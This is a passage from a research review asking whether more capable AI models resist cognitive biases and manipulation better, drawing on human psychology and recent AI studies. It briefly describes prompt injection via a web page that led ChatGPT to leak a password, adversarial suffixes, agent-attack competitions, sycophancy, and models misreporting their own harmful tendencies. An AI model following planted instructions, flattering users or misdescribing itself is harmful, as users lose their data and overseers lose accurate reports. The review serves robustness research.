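Brief online training offers some evidence of wider transfer. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* describes training by Isler and colleagues in which people answer three questions that each reveal a different bias, including the semantic illusion in the question about Moses and the Ark. They then read the correct answers and explanations. The training improved scores on the CRT-2, the set of brainteasers with little arithmetic. But it ended by telling people to rely on reflection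 in the next task. The CRT-2 was therefore cued, and the improvement may come more from the instruction than from any change in the person.

Experience in one field doesn't reliably improve judgment in others either. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters are well calibrated when they forecast rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Despite their training, doctors change their preferred treatment when its results are described as death rates instead of survival rates.

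The best sign of a more general change comes from a controlled study that Bishop and colleagues cite, in which a philosophy course made students more reflective and less reliant on intuition than a course in another subject did. If such a change lasted and reduced biases the course never mentioned, it would be good evidence that people can learn a general disposition. The results of Bishop's own course are less encouraging. Students got no better at avoiding the gambler's fallacy, even though they had been taught the rule. A general habit of questioning first answers should have helped them, unless they were already good at avoiding it.

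## What would have to be true for the human finding to carry over to AI?

The human finding carries over only if capability in AI models is enough like intelligence in people, and if manipulators exploit the kinds of bias that intelligence leaves alone. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Among people, higher general ability hardly reduces some biases unless the situation warns people about them.
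2. Someone who wants to mislead an AI model exploits biases of this kind and gives no warning.
3. An AI model's capability resembles human intelligence closely enough for the same pattern to appear.
4. So we shouldn't expect greater capability alone to make AI models robust.

If one of the premises fails, we can infer little about AI from the human evidence either way. The failure wouldn't show that capable models are hard to mislead.

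The first premise is safest for myside bias. Mandel's results on outcome bias cast doubt on Stanovich and West's longer list, so the argument starts from a few biases rather than bias in general.

### Smart but not wise

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues make the closest published comparison in *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article by psychologists and AI researchers. They argue that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser, and in University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Johnson compares AI to "a child genius". They define wisdom as the ability to handle problems that calculation can't settle, such as those where nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. People approach such problems with rules of thumb and with metacognition, which is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. In one of the article's examples, a world-class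 cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history.

Johnson and colleagues think that better metacognition would make AI more robust but that ordinary training may not produce it. Training usually rewards a model's outputs rather than its reasoning, so a model can learn to give a wise person's answers without learning to judge when its own methods are unreliable. They suggest, among other things, rewarding a model only when it both picks the right strategy and gives the right answer. They also take seriously the possibility that no amount of training will be enough unless models are built differently.

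The article separates checking one's reasoning on well-defined problems from admitting ignorance and weighing other people's perspectives. This distinction matters for reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. Practice on mathematics could well teach a model to catch its own mistakes, as people must on the CRT, without making it less likely to trust a web page. This is a conjecture, because the article reports no experiment of its own. It also uses "robust" mainly to mean reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is different from resistant to deliberate deception.

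Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, draw a similar line between a model's capabilities and its propensities, meaning tendencies such as taking risks or agreeing with the user. More capability is always better, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. A model that gives in to every objection is useless, and so is one that never accepts a correction. Their formula makes success likely only when the propensity *θ* lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

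chance of success = σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Here *a* sets how sharply success falls off near the limits. With limits of −2 and 2 and *a* = 2, a model in the middle (*θ* = 0) succeeds 96% of the time, and one at *θ* = 3 succeeds 12%. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes a standard one for ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions without enough knowledge. Propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone. A model can evidently fail an easy task because of its disposition. But the researchers induced these dispositions, so the experiment can't show whether dispositions would stay the same as capability rose.

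Some AI researchers would reject the distinction between intelligence and rationality. According to *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), Russell defined machine intelligence as a form of rationality in 1997, whereas Stanovich treats rationality as broader than intelligence. By Russell's definition, being easy to fool makes a system less intelligent. But it doesn't follow that more capable models are more robust, because capability here means benchmark scores, and a model can score high without being intelligent in Russell's sense.

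### Writers who expect capability to help

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that many people working on AI safety have assumed robustness would come naturally as systems became more capable. It presents a decent case for this assumption, which is that systems are exploitable largely because they are incompetent in places, so more competent ones should have fewer weaknesses. FAR.AI was still sceptical, because its researchers had trained a program that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games. In early 2023, before reasoning models, they guessed there was a 20% chance that someone would solve robustness before AI transformed the world, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would.

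Optimists now have better evidence. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that two OpenAI reasoning models mostly resisted attacks better when they had longer to reason, without any training against those attacks. They accept that making models bigger had done little for robustness, but argue that more time to reason helps a model apply clear rules more reliably, as it would help a judge. When the rules were ambiguous, attackers could still find loopholes. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) claims that size itself improves robustness, at least when someone plants wrong examples in a prompt and the model is already good at learning from examples.

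Zaremba's result may not conflict with the argument from human studies. In the arithmetic tests, the model was instructed to ignore any text between two markers, the only place the attacker could write. That instruction cued the model to ignore the attack, and Stanovich and West would expect thinking power to help on a cued task.

Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, is less hopeful that making models larger will make them robust. Gleave notes that more computing power and data have solved other problems that resisted a decade of research, but in FAR.AI's experiments larger models were only modestly and unevenly more robust, and training on attacks helped more than increasing size. Gleave also suspects that attacks resembling social engineering could become more effective against more capable models, which pick up more of the accidental associations in their data, a possibility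 missing from both the optimists' case and the argument from people.

### Does capability resemble intelligence?

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, the same pattern that led Spearman to propose *g* in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40 to 60% in typical human data. The figure is lower in larger samples but still high, at 66% in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) and 75% among 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

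Part of the strong general factor in models' scores comes from how developers produce models. Each new model is supposed to improve on the last, so later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything. If you tested children aged five to fifteen on spelling and the long jump, you would also find a strong general factor, because older children do better at both. Krakauer raises this problem and two others. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers work to raise scores on known benchmarks, whereas nobody designs people to do well on IQ tests.

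The same problem affects comparisons between capability and robustness. If newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, either could explain why they are harder to mislead. The overall link between capability and robustness also looks weak. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and *AgentPerturb* (2026) both found that models of similar capability could differ sharply in robustness.

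Models also differ in capability far more than students do in intelligence, and this makes the argument weaker for some biases. Suppose resistance to a bias correlates only .20 with ability among students, and models vary five times as much as the students. The range-restriction formula gives

(.20 × 5) ÷ √(1 − .04 + .04 × 25) = 1 ÷ 1.4 = .71

So a bias that seems almost unrelated to intelligence in a lecture hall could look strongly related to capability across models.

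Such a trend might have to continue a long way before anchoring disappeared. In Mandel's redwood problem, the anchoring effect was about 655 feet for people of average ability, and it shrank by about 95 feet for each standard deviation above that. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would disappear about seven standard deviations above the human average, a level that no person reaches but a model might on some tasks.

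Both calculations assume that there is a trend and that it continues in a straight line far beyond the people anyone has tested. The myside experiments mostly found no trend, so the wider range of models gives less reason to expect myside bias to disappear.

### Comparing people and changing one mind

The human studies compare different people, but a developer who wants to know whether the next model will be more robust is asking what would happen if one mind became more able. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden argued in 2003 that comparisons between people don't answer that kind of question. In their view, saying that Einstein would have failed an IQ test if he had had the intelligence of a fruit fly only restates a difference between people and fruit flies, and doesn't explain what intelligence does inside Einstein. Weinberger later objected that if a trait like intelligence is a cause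 at all, it must have effects within a person. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits the objection with spelling out the strong assumptions behind models that treat traits as causes.

There is evidence that differences between people can follow a different pattern from changes within one person. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 young adults take the same nine tests of speed and memory on about 100 days. The general factor was much weaker in one person's daily variation than in the differences between people. Going by its title, *Visibility predicts priming within but not between people* (2013) reports a similar mismatch for a much simpler effect, the influence of a briefly shown stimulus on a later response. These studies show that we can't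 infer the effect of a large rise in ability from a correlation between people. They can't tell us what that effect would be, because daily variation is tiny compared with the difference between two generations of AI model.

AI researchers can avoid this problem because they can change a model and test it again. Zaremba and colleagues did this by giving the same models more time to reason. Researchers can also compare larger and smaller models trained on the same data.

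Researchers can also measure bias better in models than in people. A person may remember the first version of a framing problem when answering the second, but a model can answer each version in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to measure how much a piece of biasing information changes a single decision. If researchers repeat each version often enough to average out chance, they could answer questions about bias in models that psychologists have struggled to answer about people.

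### Which weaknesses do attackers use?

Myside bias is an awkward analogy for manipulation. It makes people cling to their opinions, whereas a sycophantic model drops a correct answer because the user disagrees. In both cases the answer depends on something other than the evidence, but the similarity is loose, and we can't learn much about how a model responds to flattery from a study of how smokers judge the risks of smoking.

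Other attacks have no human counterpart. Gleave describes adding a string of characters to the end of a message and changing it by trial and error until the model makes a mistake. Even random characters work surprisingly well against some models. A security researcher also showed that ChatGPT could open a web page, follow instructions planted there and leak a password from the user's earlier chats. People fall for forged instructions too, but they rarely mistake the text of a web page for an order from their employer. Average bias scores also don't measure what an attacker can achieve by trying until something works.

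The premise about manipulators is therefore most plausible for attacks that would also work on a person, such as false authority, one-sided evidence and persistent disagreement. Psychology offers little guidance on other kinds of attack.

### What training adds

Researchers have found it hard to make people more careful thinkers in general. Developers have more direct influence over models, because training shapes a model's habits as well as its knowledge. A developer who wants a model to look for contrary evidence can reward it for doing so, millions of times if necessary. This difference from the human case is serious, but it supports the conclusion that capability alone doesn't make a model robust, since the robustness would come partly from training aimed at producing it.

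Training can also create faults. In preference training, people choose the better of two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. If so, people's bias towards their own side may be one source of models' sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also attributes an increase in sycophancy to preference training.

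Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each major stage of training and found that preference training accounted for at most a small part of their sycophancy. It raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and instruction tuning, when it learns to follow requests. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also traces models' cognitive biases mainly to pretraining.

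Zehr's results suggest that pretraining supplies a model's dispositions as well as its ability, and that pretraining and later training therefore don't correspond to Stanovich's algorithmic and reflective minds. If so, a developer who improves pretraining to raise a model's ability may also reduce or worsen its biases.

Pretraining also makes the standard tests less reliable. Training data includes the problems about the bat and ball, Linda the bank teller and the disease that threatens 600 people, usually with the answers. Benchmarks such as *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) test dispositions and biases taken from psychology. Johnson and colleagues recommend rewriting psychologists' problems so that they look different but keep the same structure. Otherwise, a larger model may score better only because it has memorized more, and its bias would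 seem to fall with capability when it hadn't.

### Who supplies the warning?

Paulos had nobody to remind him to look for bad news about WorldCom. A developer can put that reminder in an AI's instructions for every conversation. If warnings allow ability to reduce bias, and they take almost no effort to add, the human finding might matter little in practice.

This works only if the warning is good enough. Quite general prompting worked for Perkins's students, but models don't always respond so well. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" made no difference to models' tendency to favour themselves in five of six studies, and only a slight one in the sixth.

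A more specific warning should help more, as it did when Zaremba's models were told exactly which text to ignore. But the attacker chooses the situation after the developer has written the instructions. An attacker who knows that a model ignores commands in web pages can plant a false fact instead. The developer can't tell the model to distrust everything it reads, because most web pages are trustworthy and the model needs them to do its job. So developers can add cues to some situations, but attackers have good reason to look for situations that still lack them.

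### Four predictions

If the human pattern carries over, researchers should find four things in AI models. Only the prediction about tasks without a warning conflicts with the view that capability brings robustness, so it is the most informative one to test.

1. **On tasks that give no warning, bias stays flat as capability rises.** The problems need to be new to the models, and the models should have had similar safety training. A steady fall under those conditions would count strongly against the argument.
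2. **On tasks that do give a warning, bias falls as capability rises.** The cleanest test uses the same problems with and without the warning. If bias stayed flat in both cases, the test might just be too crude to detect any effect of capability.
3. **Specific training reduces bias even when capability stays the same.** Researchers should also check biases the training didn't cover, since otherwise the model may only have learned a rule, as many trained people seem to.
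4. **A model's account of its own susceptibility does not track its behaviour.** *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) supports this. Across nine evaluations, models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their predictions about capable AI agents in general, and they understated their own harmful behaviour. The most advanced models showed no detectable improvement. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), all 25 models denied being deferential. Robust models could also be poor judges of themselves, so this prediction bears less on whether capability brings robustness than on whether developers can find out by asking.

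## Do more capable language models show weaker cognitive biases?

More capable language models do better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. It is much less clear whether they are better at ignoring irrelevant details when they make a judgment and the question contains no warning.

In early results summarized in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), OpenAI's models made fewer errors on CRT-type problems as they grew from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and GPT-4 got more than 90% right. But some of the improvement may come from memorization, since such puzzles are in the training data.

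### Familiar puzzles in disguise

Avena and colleagues tested this by disguising well-known probability puzzles. One was the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is hidden behind one of three doors and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it. The contestant can then switch to the remaining door, which raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3.

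In the disguised version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep because its billionaire owner will pay a great deal to get it back. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary one. The contestant's own door was equally likely to hide any of the three:

- If it hides the billionaire's sheep (1/3), the host always reveals the ordinary one.
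- If it hides the ordinary sheep (1/3), the host always reveals the billionaire's sheep, which didn't happen.
- If it hides the car (1/3), the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, which gives 1/6.

The chance that the contestant already has the right door is therefore 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so staying is better. Several models answered "switch", the solution to the original problem.

Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the puzzles were disguised. The effect of memory may be larger than this drop, because some of the stronger models still recognised the original puzzles.

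The main test gave models, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, from eight companies 50 textbook exercises and 20 counterintuitive ones. Average accuracy was 96% on the textbook exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive ones, although the latter needed no advanced mathematics. ChatGPT 5.4 with its reasoning mode on did best on the counterintuitive exercises, at 84%. Reasoning helped most models much more on these than on the textbook exercises, where they had little room to improve.

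Anyone who tests a model for a human bias with yes-or-no questions could easily think they have found it when the model just has a fixed preference for "yes". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone who is probably going to a party might be there. A model that always says yes gets every "yes" item right and every "no" item wrong, so its average can look respectable. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model on whichever kind of item it did worse on, and only nine of the 29 beat chance.

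### Larger models and reasoning models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The Bias is in the Details*, with 45 models, eight biases and more than 2.8 million answers. They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, then varied the names, numbers and amount of detail. A model's resistance score is the share of its answers that don't show the bias being tested. Scores ranged from .43 for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to .82 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

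Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family shows the effect of size most clearly because it comes in seven sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Parameters (billions) | Anchoring | Framing | Stereotypes | All eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | .56 | .30 | .43 | .43 |
| 1.5 | .56 | .13 | .47 | .46 |
| 3 | .56 | .35 | .50 | .60 |
| 7 | .58 | .36 | .47 | .61 |
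| 14 | .70 | .37 | .39 | .66 |
| 32 | .72 | .60 | .40 | .69 |
| 72 | .76 | .56 | .41 | .69 |

The average rises steeply with model size and then levels off, with no gain from 32 to 72 billion parameters. Knipper and colleagues found a similar flattening across all their models. But resistance to stereotypes didn't improve with size.

The stereotype items may be at fault. In one, a model had to say whether a casually dressed, tattooed man or a formally dressed one was more likely to be a photographer. Only the answer that it could be either was scored as unbiased. But clothes are some evidence of a person's job, so choosing the tattooed man isn't clearly an error. Burgoyne's question about Kurt and his Armani suits had the same weakness.

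Knipper and colleagues say that reasoning models are better than ordinary models at resisting framing, but not other biases. The study's scores mostly support this. The table compares ordinary models with reasoning models of the same size and family that were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model.

| Family and size | Framing, ordinary | Framing, reasoning | Other seven, ordinary | Other seven, reasoning |
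|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | .13 | .36 | .50 | .49 |
| Qwen 7B | .36 | .69 | .65 | .60 |
| Qwen 14B | .37 | .83 | .71 | .69 |
| Qwen 32B | .60 | .87 | .71 | .77 |
| Llama 8B | .42 | .71 | .64 | .62 |
| Llama 70B | .70 | .72 | .75 | .74 |

Only the 32-billion-parameter pair improved on the other seven biases. QwQ-32B, a different reasoning model of that size, did even better, at .80. Reasoning may therefore help with more biases in some models, but it didn't in most of these pairs.

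The framing items probably explain the pattern. In one, the reader chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon's success rate is 89%, so a model that subtracts the mortality rate from 100% gets the answer right. The item gives both figures, whereas in the classic disease problem each person sees only one wording.

### Thinking for longer

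Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used a design much closer to the disease problem. The study used 30 short management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had two versions that were supposed to differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a number mentioned in passing. Models saw one version at a time and chose from 7 or 11 options on a scale. Kraishan compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four families across 12,350 calls, and varied how long the reasoning models could think.

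The bias score for a scenario is

*s* = *k* × (average answer to the biasing version − average answer to the neutral version) ÷ (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of options and *k* is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the model moved the way people do. Suppose there are 11 options, people's answers rise when they see an anchor, and a model's average goes from 5 to 7. Its score is 2 ÷ 10 = +.20. If the average fell to 3 instead, the score would be −.20.

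This signed score shows the direction of the shift. The absolute score ignores the sign and shows how much the irrelevant detail mattered. A model with +.20 on one scenario and −.20 on another has an average signed score of 0, which makes it look unbiased, but its average absolute score is .20.

Reasoning models showed no less bias on the absolute score. Averaged across the families, they scored .031 higher than their non-reasoning counterparts, with a 95% interval from −.010 to +.074. The counterparts mostly scored about .25, so even the low end of the interval would be a small reduction, and reasoning probably didn't reduce bias much on these scenarios.

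Thinking for longer made no reliable difference either, but Kraishan set only a maximum number of thinking tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models didn't always use more when it rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 did, going from none to an average of 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more than 1,000 whatever the limit. The result therefore covers short and moderate amounts of thinking, not the hours an AI agent may spend on a hard problem.

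### Away from the human direction

Most of the shifts went the opposite way from people's.

| Bias | Average signed score |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | +.163 |
| Availability (judging likelihood by what comes to mind) | −.035 |
| Escalation of commitment (the sunk-cost effect) | −.070 |
| Confirmation bias | −.139 |
| Framing | −.336 |
| Loss aversion | −.586 |

With only five scenarios per bias, the results are statistically reliable just for anchoring and framing. But all seven models scored in the same direction on every bias except availability, so the negative scores are unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training.

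Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have overcorrected the models. If people reward answers that sound rational, a model might learn to correct for a familiar bias even when that bias is absent. This is a hypothesis, since the study didn't compare models before and after such training.

The loss aversion result has another possible explanation. Kraishan notes that a chooser who maximised the expected payoff would show the same reversal. But such a chooser ignores irrelevant details, so it should score zero if the two versions differ only in something irrelevant. If it would score well below zero, the versions must differ in a way that matters, and at least part of the −.586 isn't bias. Loss aversion accounts for roughly a third or more of the average absolute score, so any part of it that isn't bias could hide a real benefit of reasoning. Kraishan checked each bias separately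 and found no reliable decline with longer thinking, but five scenarios are enough to detect only a large decline.

The anchoring result is harder to dismiss, because every model moved its estimate towards the number it had read. This may be because the anchoring scenarios require an estimate that no rule determines. A model can apply "ignore sunk costs" as soon as it recognises the situation, but it can't work out what number to give from "ignore the anchor". People have the same difficulty, and anchoring stayed strong even among the more able participants in Mandel's experiment.

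Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the anchoring score on all five scenarios, but only by .015 on average, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect. The reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = .057).

### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning helped little except on framing. Their framing items contain figures that a model can convert and compare. Kraishan's models were never given the two versions together, so they could not compare them. LeBoeuf and Shafir found the same contrast in people, for whom a higher need for cognition seemed to help only when they saw both wordings.

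The studies also score bias differently. Knipper and colleagues count only answers that show the human bias, so a model that errs in the opposite direction looks resistant. Kraishan uses an absolute score, which treats errors in either direction as bias.

The range of models tested also matters. Knipper and colleagues included models as small as half a billion parameters, some of which could probably barely follow the question. Kraishan tested only fairly strong models, so that sample has the same range restriction as studies of university students. Bias may fall as a weak model becomes competent and then stop falling, which would fit both sets of results.

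Kraishan's results fit the prediction that bias on tasks without a warning stays flat as capability rises. But they concern thinking time, and a larger or better-trained model might behave differently. Knipper's results are evidence against the prediction for anchoring bias, which fell as model size increased in the Qwen family. Neither study held safety training constant across models, so neither is a clean test of the prediction.

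### Predicting where a belief will go

Myside bias is difficult to score because it can be rational to distrust evidence against a well-founded belief. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a rule from probability theory. People who update by Bayes' rule should expect their later belief, on average, to equal their present one, because if they expected to become more confident, they should be more confident already.

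Ana, who is 90% sure that a food additive is safe, obeys this rule. From the figures given earlier, there is a 70% chance that the new study will report that the additive is safe, which would raise her confidence to 96.4%. There is a 30% chance that it will report the opposite, which would lower her confidence to 75%. Her expected confidence is

0.70 × 96.4% + 0.30 × 75% = 67.5% + 22.5% = 90%

Her greater trust in a favourable study therefore doesn't break the rule. If she instead dismissed an unfavourable study and stayed at 90%, her expected confidence would be 67.5% + 27% = 94.5%. Anyone could then predict that reading the study would make her surer, whatever the truth about the additive.

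The Martingale Score looks for this predictability across many questions. It is the slope *M* in

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

and it should be about zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Suppose *M* is .10 and a belief of 50% doesn't move. A model that starts at 80% goes to 83% after one step of reasoning, and one that starts at 20% goes to 17%. The gap from 50% grows by a tenth at each step, so after five steps the first model is at 98%, possibly without having learned anything new.

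He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The models forecast events, judged claims from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had positive entrenchment scores. Entrenchment was worst on the Reddit claims, which are matters of opinion that nobody can check. Their average score was .103, compared with .086 for the paper decisions and .037 for forecasting.

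Telling models to consider that they might be wrong barely helped. The average entrenchment score across step-by-step reasoning and debate was .072 with that instruction and .075 without it. Having two copies of a model argue opposite sides reduced entrenchment more. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically for reasoning, was clearly the least entrenched. This suggests that such training helps, but the evidence comes from one model, and He and colleagues didn't study reasoning models systematically.

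A positive score doesn't always mean bias. A model might start out too cautious, putting 60% on things that are true 90% of the time, and then reach the right figure by reasoning. Its beliefs would move predictably, but towards the truth. In the forecasting task, however, setups with scores further from zero tended to make worse forecasts, so caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation there. Measurement adds error too, because another language model estimated the beliefs from the written reasoning. But random error in the starting belief would lower the score, so it can't explain why nearly all the scores were positive.

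### Testing a guess

Confirmation bias also affects which evidence people look for. In 1960 Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 hears "yes" and learns little. If they tried 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit their guess, they would also hear "yes" and learn that the guess was wrong.

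In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models 45 turns at similar problems. For each model, they divided the number of tests that didn't fit its current guess by the number that did, so a low ratio suggests confirmation bias. In Wason's study, people who got the rule right the first time had a ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the rest. The table shows the Qwen3 models with thinking mode off and on.

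| Model | Rules found, off | Rules found, on | Ratio, off | Ratio, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking made all three models better at finding rules, even though they tried to disprove their guesses less often. Across different models, however, those with a higher ratio of such attempts tended to find more rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 73%, and a ratio of 0.66. In this case, differences between models don't show how a single model changes as it becomes more able.

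The ratio is a rough measure because a test that fits the guess can also prove it wrong if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, which makes this less of a problem.

They also tried a prompt, borrowed from research on people, that told models to take a property of their last test and try its opposite. With thinking on, models found significantly more rules and tried to break their guesses significantly more often. With thinking off, success improved only slightly and the ratio didn't change reliably. In people, instructions to reason logically had likewise helped only those with high cognitive capacity. The models' results support the prediction that capability matters more once a warning is given. But even with the prompt, two of the three Qwen3 models had lower ratios with thinking on than off, so thinking made them respond more to the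 warning without making them less biased.

The benefit could persist without the prompt. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own prompted answers, the model also did better on a different discovery task, and the share of hard competition maths problems it solved within six attempts rose from 33% to 60%. Training people has rarely improved their performance on tasks so different from the ones they practised.

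### Reasoning towards a side

Models don't seem to reproduce the political form of myside bias. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four studies in which party cues or politicised information had moved Americans' opinions. In one study, people who expected to justify their party loyalty moved towards their party's position on an energy law. No model's opinions followed the human pattern closely across the versions of any study.

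That isn't evidence that the models reason fairly. A model with no party has no side to defend, so the cues may have had no loyalty to trigger. The models' opinions also followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. Many models declined to answer, and the reasoning models did so more often than the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave too few answers for any of the four comparisons. The ten models were mostly small or older ones, such as GPT-4o mini and o3-mini.

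### Do models see their own biases?

None of these studies had models compare their own biases with those of other models, which is how psychologists measure the bias blind spot in people. The closest experiments measure a bias itself rather than awareness of it. *Play Favorites* (2025) examines whether models are too generous to their own answers when they act as judges. GPT, Claude and Mistral models mostly showed little or no such favouritism, and Llama models were harsh on their own answers.

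Researchers could test for a blind spot fairly easily, because the method in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* already scores the bias in a single decision. They could ask the model beforehand how much the biasing information would sway it and how much it would sway other models, then check both estimates against the measured bias.

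Until someone does this, the prediction that a model's description of itself won't track its behaviour rests on indirect evidence, mainly that models are poor at predicting their own harmful actions.

### The newest models

The tests of cognitive bias used models that are no longer the best. Avena's study tested the most recent ones, ChatGPT 5.4 and its contemporaries, while the newest in Kraishan's panel were GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models have been tested on research judgment, using questions whose answers nobody can look up, but those tests don't measure bias.

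Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asked which proposal in each pair was better, and scored their choices against reference answers from experienced researchers. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these reference answers 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60%, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. But models that had improved greatly at other work showed no clear improvement on this task.

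Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, got a very different result by scoring outcomes instead of agreement with experts. Models designed a series of machine-learning experiments and saw the results of each before planning the next. The best, Opus 5.5, reached comparable results with less than half the computing time that the best human expert needed. By that measure, leading models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025. The results may differ partly because experts' preferences are an imperfect standard, so a model can disagree with them and be right. Feedback probably also helped, since models could learn from a failed experiment that an idea was wrong, much as they could from a warning. A model comparing two written proposals gets no such signal.

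## Does AI resistance to manipulation come from capability or from specific training?

The largest gains in resistance that researchers can trace to a cause come from specific training, though more capable models also seem better at sticking to a fact when a user disputes it. Most of the evidence concerns three kinds of manipulation. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to follow instructions that its user or developer never gave, often by hiding them in a web page or email. In a jailbreak, someone words a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with the user ahead of being accurate.

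### Comparing models with one another

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a public competition in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 leading models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Attackers succeeded against every model on every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

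The organisers then replayed successful attacks on 19 models and compared the results with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The attacks succeeded less often on more capable models, a correlation the organisers call "non-negligible". They still conclude that capability has little consistent effect, because o3-mini and o4-mini are about equally capable but differ greatly in robustness. GPT-4.5 is also about ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but it is not proportionally harder to attack.

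Benchmark scores and robustness can still be correlated despite a few exceptions like these, just as intelligence and rational thinking are correlated even though some clever people are irrational. But the exceptions show that a developer can't tell how robust a particular model is from its benchmark scores. Thinking time was no better a guide, since extended reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

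*Safetywashing* (2024) had already found a related problem with safety tests in general. Across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability, so a developer could appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model. A high correlation may mean that capability makes models safer, or only that the test measures capability.

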